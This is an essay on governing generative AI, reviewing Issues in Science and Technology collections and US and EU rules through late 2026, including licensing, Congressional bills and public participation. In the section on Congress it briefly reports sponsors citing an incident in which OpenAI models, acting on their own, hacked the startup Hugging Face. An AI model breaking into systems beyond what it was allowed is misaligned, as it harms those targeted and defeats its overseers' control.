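# Issues in Science and Technology essays on governing generative AI, 2023 onward

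## The journal and the policy debate it joined

*Issues in Science and Technology* is an American quarterly of essays on science and technology policy. It is published by Arizona State University and the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scientists that advises the US government. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the journal ran a series of essays on how to govern generative AI, meaning systems trained on large collections of existing material to produce text, images or other content. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, the kind of generative AI that trains on text. The essays argue about what form the rules should take, who should have a say in them, and who should be responsible for harm. Sixteen of them came out in two collections in 2024, while the US government and the European Union were still working out their first rules. Much of what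 those governments decided has since been changed or dropped.

### A journal of opinion

Frank Press, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, introduced the first issue in the fall of 1984 with a statement titled *From the Academies*, in which he promised "an independent journal of opinion" with room for every credible point of view. The Academies normally state their views in consensus reports, written by committees that study a problem, often at the government's request. The AI essays are therefore not findings of the National Academies, even though an Academy publishes them. The journal's *About Us* page carries a disclaimer to this effect covering everything it prints.

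Lisa Margonelli edits the journal now. Margonelli's fall 2023 anniversary essay, *A 40-Year Conversation*, lists subjects from the first issue, including ballistic missile defense, air bags and Medicare. Kevin Finneran was editor-in-chief from 1991 to 2019 and handed over to Daniel Sarewitz. The University of Texas at Dallas was a co-publisher for most of Finneran's tenure, and Arizona State joined in 2013. In the farewell column *Keep on Truckin’*, Finneran (2019) admitted that the journal had been "a bit top-heavy" with famous names in its early years and worried, more than three years before ChatGPT, that too few national leaders were seriously discussing artificial intelligence.

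The journal's essays are short by academic standards. Its undated author guidelines, *Editorial Information*, set a length of 4,000 to 5,000 words for a feature and about half that for a "perspective". Researchers, officials and business people write the essays for readers outside their own field, and each essay is supposed to lead to a recommendation for action. The journal forbids authors to use generative AI to write any part of a pitch or article, according to its *Contact Us* page.

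Readers respond to essays in the Forum, a section that has run since the second issue. The letter writers are mostly experts in the essay's subject. Letters are about 500 words long, which is enough to challenge a premise or point out a missing case but hardly enough to develop a rival proposal.

### Two collections from 2024

"An AI Society" appeared in the Winter 2024 issue. The issue's contents page, *Deepening Engagement* (2024), lists it among many features, including pieces on the bioeconomy and an ocean current in the Gulf of Mexico. The feature has eleven essays by social scientists and humanities scholars. They came out of a working group on AI and justice that Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social and political effects, convened at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The *An AI Society* page lists essays on copyright, the loss of cultural variety, military targeting, public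 attention as a scarce resource, and experiments that companies run on users without their consent. One essay concerns "ground truth", the answers people prepare for developers to check a system's output against. Others cover the history of machine learning, public participation and corporate oversight.

The second collection, "Strategies to Govern AI Effectively", has more official origins, which *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025) describes. In summer 2023 Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, joined with Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and David Lane of Sunnylands, a retreat center in Rancho Mirage, California, to invite just over two dozen experts to discuss AI. The group met online on 29 and 30 November 2023 and in person at Sunnylands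 from 8 to 10 February 2024. Sunnylands lists Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Vinton Cerf of Google and three Nobel laureates among the participants.

The conveners had commissioned background papers for these meetings. On 21 May 2024 the group published an editorial on generative AI and scientific integrity in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It set out five principles for researchers who use AI, such as disclosing that use and checking what the system produces, and called for a standing council to keep the guidance up to date. The same day *Issues* published digests of four of the papers:

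- Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser on earlier attempts to manage new technologies, from nuclear weapons to the polygraph
- Urs Gasser on the emerging norms of AI governance
- Alex John London on justice as a framework for innovation
- Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman on working with struggling communities

The fifth essay on the *Strategies to Govern AI Effectively* page is Mary L. Gray's, on human rights in AI research. The University of Pennsylvania Press volume that Jamieson and colleagues edited contains the full papers behind the other four essays, but none that matches Gray's. Gasser's chapter takes up about forty pages of the book, while *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024) took up about five in the journal's Summer issue. Despite the collection's broad title, the panel's brief was AI in scientific research, though several of the essays go well beyond it.

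### What the authors were answering

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first major official US guidance to follow was the AI Risk Management Framework, published on 26 January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress had ordered NIST to write it before ChatGPT came out, so the framework was not really a response to the chatbot. The framework is voluntary and divides the handling of AI risk into four functions. *Govern* covers an organization's policies and who inside it is responsible. *Map* covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. *Measure* covers testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* covers deciding which to treat first, and how.

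In an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs did not stop, and no government forced them to. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

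President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required some AI developers to report to the government but did not require them to get a license. Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, for instance to write guidance on labeling AI-generated content and on testing models for dangerous abilities. Its main requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president collect information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

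The European Union's AI Act is a statute and is far more demanding. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the EU's member governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Sunnylands digests came out. Its duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk.

The act's top level covers practices it bans outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the rules before they sell it. The third level requires openness. For example, people must be able to tell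 that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls outside these three levels and gets no new obligations.

Large language models fit this scheme badly, because one model can have many uses at every level. The Council and the European Parliament therefore added a separate chapter on "general-purpose" models while negotiating the law. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The act presumes that a model belongs in this top group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold.

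### Where the rules stand in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the administration's first day (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026). The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and its reporting duty ended with it.

The NIST framework remained in place after the order ended because its mandate came from Congress. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework is still voluntary at the federal level, but it has gained some legal force elsewhere. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a company can defend itself by showing that it found its own violation through internal review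 and substantially followed NIST's generative AI document.

With no comprehensive federal statute in place, states wrote their own AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. By then New York and California had passed laws on the most advanced models, and members of both parties in Congress were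 circulating a draft that would override some state laws for a time.

Alarm over Mythos, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, led to the next order. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett of the White House then suggested a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines. The administration dropped the idea. A leaked draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with new models before their release, but Trump withdrew it in May on the day he was due to sign it. The version of 2 June allowed 30 days.

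That order is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", a select group of early users. The period is therefore measured from this limited release, which can come well before the public one. NIST, which had been central to Biden's approach, has only a consulting role. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

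CSIS expected little to change, since most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights rated the order more highly in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), arguing that testing actual capabilities was a better foundation for review than Biden's order had offered. But it is difficult to draw the line between harmless and dangerous models. Ferren and Nguyen discuss the order separately in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, and Nguyen points out that a model can look harmless when tested in isolation and become a potent weapon once somebody connects it to other software.

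The word "voluntary" looked doubtful within weeks, when the administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from public access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) added that OpenAI had apparently limited its GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request, and called the result a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that agrees with the foundation on little, also called it that. The phrase seems fair as a description of what happened that summer, but it is less exact as law, because the compulsion came from export controls and the June order still disclaims any power to license. The withdrawal was not permanent for the product line, since Anthropic announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

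Outsiders have had trouble judging the voluntary framework because the White House has kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

Europe has kept its AI law, but a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which had been due in August 2026. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the current timetable.

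| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; transparency rules for certain content generators already on sale before August 2026 |
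| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a "sandbox" where firms can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The ninth ban is a real addition, but a new date for the high-risk rules will not fix the practical problem behind the delay. A company that follows the official technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the act, but most of those standards are missing. The Commission requested them in May 2023. Europe's standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one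 standard, on quality management.

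## What form AI rules should take

Gasser's *Governing AI With Intelligence* surveys the AI rules that existed by mid-2024 and offers future rulemakers three pieces of advice. He compares the AI governance landscape to the Amazon rainforest because hundreds of ethics principles were emerging alongside technical standards, international agreements and bills, without a common plan.

Governments differed in how much they left to industry. Japan, Singapore and India relied largely on self-regulation and standards, while Canada, Brazil and China preferred to write binding rules. Governments also differed in how broadly their rules applied. A "horizontal" rule applies to most or all AI systems, while a sector rule applies to one industry or use. Gasser's main example of a horizontal rule is the EU AI Act. He contrasts it with the United States, where Congress was deadlocked and President Biden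 acted by executive order.

The two approaches overlap in practice. The EU act covers every industry, but a company still has to work out how it applies to each use of AI.

Gasser also sorts rules by what they do. Some constrain the technology, like the bans on facial recognition in some US cities or Europe's requirements for high-risk systems. Others enable it, through subsidies or regulatory sandboxes. A third group levels the playing field. He includes disclosure duties here, because they narrow the knowledge gap between AI companies and everyone else, along with AI literacy classes and worker training. A single law can do all three, as the EU act does, so calling someone "for" or "against" regulation is a poor description of their position.

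Governments everywhere have much the same goals for these rules, which are to protect people's rights, look after established economic interests and encourage innovation. Gasser still warns countries with no AI law against simply copying another's. AI rules rest on a country's existing economic and social policies and reflect its values, so the EU act "cannot be transplanted wholesale". He doesn't give an example, but the act's technical standards provide one. A country that copied the text without having standards bodies like Europe's would impose duties that companies had no practical way to meet.

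### Rules that are easy to change

Gasser's first recommendation is "tentative governance", meaning rules that leave room for learning. AI changes quickly, and there is little evidence about which rules produce which results, so lawmakers should make rules easy to update and to revoke when they no longer serve their purpose. He would also lift some rules in controlled experiments, so that companies and regulators can find an application's risks before many people depend on it.

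He takes his next idea, interoperability, from software. Countries would keep their different laws but agree on some parts, such as a method for assessing risk. Something similar has happened within the United States, where Texas law gives legal weight to NIST's voluntary guidance. Finally, he recommends training and assisting the people who apply the rules in a hospital or a bank. He thinks this support often matters as much as the policy itself, and Europe's missing technical standards are an example.

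A weakness of tentative governance is that a rule that is easy to revise is also easy to scrap. A president can change an executive order without Congress, so Biden's order was about as flexible as a rule can be, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. It is hard to say whether that revocation counts as tentative governance.

I don't think Gasser's criteria support that reading.

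His test is whether a rule still serves its purpose, which requires someone to examine what the rule achieved. A first-day revocation leaves no time for that, but his criteria would not have prevented it. He says when a rule should end, but not who decides, on what evidence, or what applies in the meantime.

About 15 months after the revocation, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the same White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The June 2026 order followed, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights rated it above Biden's order. A defender of the revocation could argue that the government learned anyway. However, it changed its mind because of the shock of Mythos, not because it reviewed the old order. Gasser also wanted all parties to learn about the risks, which a secret framework makes difficult.

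One remedy is for Congress to require the rules and their periodic review, and let an agency change the technical details. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework works roughly like this, which is why it outlived Biden's order. The way Europe postponed its high-risk rules also compares well with the revocation of that order, because it took an amending regulation and legislators had to agree on a public text.

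### Three replies to Gasser

The journal's Forum printed three letters about the essay in Fall 2024, under the title *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. In one, an emeritus professor of computer science at Southern Methodist University wrote that policymakers should look beyond AI's direct consequences to its effects on jobs and energy. The professor cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs, and another that the AI sector could use as much energy as the Netherlands by 2027. The professor also wrote that new kinds of work have historically made up for automation, and that AI may help to save energy.

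Most of the rules in Gasser's survey are poorly suited to these effects, which don't come from any one product. A regulator could test a chatbot thoroughly before its release and learn nothing about how many clerks will lose their jobs. Labor and energy policy would have to address such effects.

In a letter, Harvard's 300th Anniversary University Professor liked the call for capacity-building but thought it left out power, because teaching people about AI does not give them a say when others choose a system's purpose, its data and the acceptable level of risk. The professor proposed experiments in including workers' groups, Indigenous groups and religious organizations in both governance and design.

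The most skeptical letter came from a distinguished fellow of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, who doubted that the variety of national strategies shows an emerging consensus. The fellow suggested that it is at least as good a sign of failure to reach one, and wrote that decades of work on AI ethics have not produced agreement on how much risk to accept for what benefit. This is a little unfair to Gasser, who claimed a growing consensus only about AI's challenges and opportunities and said plainly that there was less agreement about guardrails. But later events have supported the fellow's doubts about guardrails. The US government dropped its main set of rules within a year of the essay, and the EU later delayed some of its own.

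The same letter argues that people who warn that regulation will slow innovation need evidence both that it does and that the innovation would have benefited anyone beyond the industry. This point applies to the whole debate over licensing.

### A federal agency that licenses developers

A licensing rule requires developers to get a government permit before building or releasing certain AI systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed the idea to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted a new agency that would license any effort above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said something similar soon afterward, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

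The other witnesses that day were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported broad support at the hearing for a new agency, which it called "a terrible idea". Senators and witnesses suggested two models, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Several senators backed some kind of agency that year. The American Spectator reported that Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Lindsey Graham had proposed one that could force platforms to stop operating.

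Supporters of licensing say it is ordinary practice in dangerous industries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*. It also cites a poll from January 2022, before ChatGPT, in which a thin majority of 52 percent favored advance approval for certain AI systems. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* draws on the FDA's history. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people in the United States, many of them children. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

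But AI models are not much like drugs. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model can behave differently across a nearly infinite range of inputs and uses. Carpenter (2024) also thinks drug-style approval fits AI poorly if regulators apply it simplistically, because the product they would be approving is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

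These are good reasons to distrust a certificate that calls a model safe, but weaker reasons to skip testing. If a developer already knows that its model can break into operating systems, uncertainty about what else the model can do strengthens the case for testing it before release.

Another objection is that the government already has enough agencies. The International Center for Law & Economics says that the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the FDA already enforce laws against deception, discrimination and unsafe products, whether or not an algorithm is involved. This works well for a biased hiring tool but less well for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because consumer protection and employment law mostly apply after the harm has happened.

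Licenses might also protect the companies that ask for them. Legal review and paperwork cost a large firm little relative to its revenue, and the International Center for Law & Economics warns that such fixed costs keep small competitors out. Brookings shares this concern about competition and considers a license insufficient on its own. Altman's threshold would spare small firms at first, but a newcomer would need a license just as it began to threaten the leaders.

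Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are harder to control through licensing. An agency can revoke a company's license, but it cannot recall copies already on other people's computers. A developer abroad may never apply for a license. Licensing could still stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but the agency would have to act before the model was released.

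*AI Regulation*, an essay from Stanford University, compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and warns that proposals can be technically impossible, illegal or likely to backfire. A licensing system created by the president, for example, would need existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, according to Just Security, and courts would quickly block one that had neither.

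Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing AI in 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They returned to the subject in 2026 with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. By then, the idea was circulating in a Republican White House.

### What Congress is considering

The Senate's main negotiations in September 2026 were about something close to a license. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge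 the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

A license requires a company to wait for permission, whereas this draft would apparently let it go ahead unless the government stopped it. That would burden companies less, but it would work only if officials knew enough about a model in time to act. Unsurprisingly, then, the negotiators were arguing over who should run the safety tests. They had published no text by mid-September.

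The House has a more detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising an earlier draft and narrowed the part that would override state law. In Gasser's terms, this bill mostly levels the playing field, while the Senate draft constrains. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

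Two narrower bills deal with emergencies and testing. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The other would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, making it much harder for the next president to abolish. The House science committee advanced that bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

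Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticize leaders for swinging between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They want Congress to choose a middle course that includes a role for civil society and the people AI affects.

### Lessons from earlier technologies

Comparisons of AI with drugs and nuclear power are common in this debate. In a report on four historical cases, RAND observes that people already use such comparisons to justify particular models of AI governance. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser examine three precedents in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (2024) and conclude that self-policing by experts has never been enough.

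Aidinoff and Kaiser's first case is nuclear secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the silence and took it to confirm that a bomb was possible. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear research secret from the moment they were created and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. Officials then used secrecy rules against their critics, and the Soviet Union built its bombs anyway. Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some secrets deserved protection, but they think the system as a whole blocked legitimate research, investment and political debate.

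The warning about secrecy applies well to the classified tests and unpublished framework of 2026, but the analogy fails for materials. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which a government can own and guard. Private companies build AI models, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but they have many ordinary uses.

Biotechnology is the more hopeful case. In the mid-1970s, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Most researchers complied. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 proposed safety rules, which became the basis of federal guidelines for government-funded research in June 1976. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, then held months of public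 hearings and passed its own ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements.

The voluntary pause became binding law in under three years, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. This doesn't prove that the ordinance helped, since Harvard and MIT were already there, but it is a counterexample to the claim that strict rules must drive innovation away. The comparison with AI is weaker on enforcement. Federal funders could attach conditions to grants, and a city could inspect a laboratory inside its limits, but neither has much power over a company that pays for its own research and serves customers everywhere. The biologists also asked for a halt to their own work, whereas the 2023 open letter on AI asked competing companies to give up a commercial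 race.

The polygraph shows what can happen when only one sector sets a rule. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, tried his lie detector on a real crime in 1921. After a murder trial in 1922, a federal court held that scientific evidence had to come from methods that scientists generally accepted, and the polygraph failed that test. Employers had no such rule. By 1983 a congressional research office estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring. Aidinoff and Kaiser call this "unchecked propagation". That overstates the case, because Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants in 1988, although this was 67 years after Larson's first case.

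Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms and found false matches a hundred times more often for images of Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe, yet American police forces buy such systems freely. They describe the technology as unregulated, although the city bans Gasser describes are an exception. The polygraph is a better guide to facial recognition than to generative AI, because its critics could rely on the fact that it didn't work. Generative AI works well at many tasks and keeps improving, so a rule that depends on its unreliability may not last.

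Aidinoff and Kaiser end by calling for recurring reviews by specialists and outsiders. These would partly fill a gap in tentative governance, because a scheduled review gives a government an occasion to examine a rule before dropping it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, lists ten steps toward containing AI in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), including safety audits, an "Apollo program" for safety research and an equivalent of the nuclear treaties. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, find many of these proposals naive. Putting a man on the moon was a daunting engineering problem, they say, but an international AI safety program would be more like trying to end poverty, where money and engineering are not enough. They are more sympathetic to his calls for government involvement and international agreements, though they doubt that American or European leadership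 could produce global rules.

Their criticism is stronger against the treaty than against the research program, because governments can fund safety engineering without first agreeing on how to govern AI. Suleyman also suggested export controls as a way to slow AI development and gain time. When the US government used them in June 2026, it applied them to models that Anthropic had already finished.

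## Who should have a say in governing AI

Licensing, audits and voluntary testing all leave the main decisions to officials, companies and the experts they hire. Several essays in "An AI Society" argue that this group is too small. None of them makes the whole case alone, but together they supply three premises:

1. Some of AI's harms come from the method developers use and the data they choose, so they aren't just bugs waiting for a better engineer.
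2. Many of the harms fall on society as a whole, including people who never use AI.
3. Rules written for risks that officials expect will miss harms that people are already living with.

All three claims are at least partly true. The conclusion that the public should help govern AI needs further argument, because specialists can be the best people to handle a problem even when it affects everybody.

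### What developers choose

*History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (2024), by Stanford communication scholar Xiaochang Li, traces today's machine learning to a speech recognition group at IBM. Earlier researchers had tried to give computers rules describing how language works. In the 1970s the IBM group instead used statistics from a large body of text to predict the most likely sequence of words. IBM had unusual computing power, and it had the text partly by accident. During a federal antitrust case that ran from 1969 to 1982, IBM's keypunch operators copied over 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards. The researchers turned this into about 100 million words of training data.

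Li argues that a system built this way predicts what a process will produce without any account of how the process works. On this view, misinformation is a predictable result of the method. Collecting more data, a common remedy, repeats the method and can mean more tracking of people who are already treated badly. Li concludes that machine learning may be the wrong tool for some purposes.

Li also wrote that large language models "gauge only how likely it is for a sequence of text to appear". In early 2024 that was a fair description of how models learned from raw text, although developers were already adjusting chatbots with human ratings. It is a poor description of what models can do now. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow reports in *The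 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that rejects any invalid step. Even if the model was still just producing likely text, doing that can include getting very hard mathematics right, so the word "only" is no longer informative.

A narrower version of Li's argument still holds. Lean checks mathematical proofs without relying on anyone's opinion, but no such program exists for deciding whether a news summary is fair or a defendant should get bail. In those cases, people have to decide what counts as a right answer.

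Florian Jaton, a sociologist who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, describes how they use ground truth datasets in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (2024). In supervised learning, people label the examples in such a dataset, and developers use some of the examples to build the algorithm and the rest to test it. Most generative AI relies on self-supervised learning, which needs no labels for training, but developers still use target outputs to evaluate the result. Jaton wants social scientists and computer scientists to work together to document how teams make ground truth datasets.

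Jaton goes too far in adding that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied, because nobody had supplied the refutation. Jaton's point about human choices is much harder to dispute. Jill Walker Rettberg gives an everyday example in *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives* (2024). Rettberg searched in Norwegian for help installing a dryer and got what looked like machine translations from abroad, mostly about gas dryers, which Norwegians don't use.

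Dennis Yi Tenen, a literary scholar at Columbia, wrote in the journal's Forum that a model trained on Norwegian texts would serve Norwegians better. Engineers could build such a model. But Tenen added that no engineering can make a model fairer than the world it represents. If so, letting the public inspect datasets won't make models fair either. Li and Jaton show that technical work involves value judgments, but that doesn't mean outsiders would make those judgments better.

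### Harms that everyone shares

In *Make AI a Public Problem* (2024), Mike Ananny draws a reason to involve outsiders from the philosopher John Dewey's idea of a public problem, a harm with indirect consequences that people have to manage collectively, whatever their own wealth or interests. Dirty air is one example. Ananny thinks generative AI is another, because people increasingly use it to learn about the world and each other. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain climate change gets a statistically acceptable account. When such accounts contain invented facts, people start to distrust information in general, including those who have never used a chatbot.

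In *Protect Information Systems to Preserve Attention* (2024), Mark Andrejevic argues that public attention is limited. Governments once justified regulating broadcasters on the grounds that few channels were available. Content is now plentiful, but people have limited time to follow public affairs, and personalized entertainment could take all of it. Andrejevic is alarmed by the physicist César Hidalgo's suggestion that each citizen could have a software agent that infers their political preferences and acts on them. He would regulate to protect the shared information environment, whereas AI executives mostly talk about the dangers of individual products.

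Andrejevic's argument is riskier than the old one about channels. Radio frequencies are scarce, which gave regulators a limited job. Novels and newspapers compete for attention too, so a government could use this argument to regulate almost any speech. The US Supreme Court upheld a right of reply for people attacked on the air in 1969, but struck down a similar rule for newspapers in 1974. Andrejevic doesn't say who would decide what deserves the public's attention, and letting a government decide seems alarming.

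Ananny's argument has a different weakness. Air pollution is clearly a public problem, yet specialists in government agencies do most of the daily work of controlling it. A citizen can want clean air without having a view on the right sulfur limit. Ananny could accept this, since he objects to handing public problems to "private interests or charismatic authorities", and a public agency is neither. But relying on agencies leaves the public with the smaller role of choosing the goals and replacing officials who fail to meet them.

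He also tells readers to reject the claim that generative AI is both an existential threat and a problem only technologists can manage. These are separate claims. If AI might kill everyone, then everyone has a stake in how it is managed, which is a good reason not to leave it to the companies.

### Harms that officials didn't expect

Karine Gentelet, a social scientist in Quebec, gives talks on AI and human rights to groups including teachers, retirees, union members and First Peoples. In *Get Citizens' Input on AI Deployments* (2024), she reports that they repeatedly tell her nobody asks about their experience before introducing a system that affects them. Some fear legal action if they protest. Gentelet says the European, Canadian and American plans of the time set guardrails for expected threats but included no early warning system for what citizens experience.

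Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, but the final EU AI Act partly addresses her concern by letting anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the act. That does little for someone whose problem the act doesn't cover. The founder of Measure, a group that does community-led evaluation, writes in an essay for the Social Science Research Council that the people a system harms often notice first, and that institutions dismiss what they say as anecdotal until the harm is widespread.

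The best objection to relying on citizens to report problems comes from an example Gentelet herself cites, a 2021 paper on software that predicts how students will do. Rural students in Brazil may differ from urban ones in their fluency in the official language and the quality of their schools, but there is too little data on them, so developers fold them into a larger group and the software doesn't account for their needs. The students have no way of knowing this, so a warning system that waits for citizens' reports would miss the harm. An auditor with access to the data might find it. Governments need both citizen reports and expert audits because they catch different problems.

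### Whether everyone really agrees on oversight

Emmanuel Didier, a sociologist at the École Normale Supérieure, thinks that even experts who disagree about AI reach the same conclusion. In *The Question Isn't Asset or Threat; It's Oversight* (2024), he discusses a joint interview in Le Monde with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Bengio considers ChatGPT revolutionary and therefore dangerous, because nobody fully understands how such systems work and their errors are believable. Didier compares this view to the philosopher Hans Jonas's case for extreme caution with new technology, and thinks it supports ethical guidelines.

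LeCun, who then worked for Meta, saw nothing revolutionary in ChatGPT. He thought the real risk of fake news was its spread, and that AI tools could flag fake content much as spam filters catch junk mail. Didier asks who would decide what counts as a better decision. Drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, he answers that democracies settle such questions through law. He concludes that both positions lead to oversight of the companies building AI.

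Didier himself supplies much of the reasoning he attributes to LeCun. In his account, LeCun proposes better filters, and regulation comes up only when Didier brings in Schumpeter.

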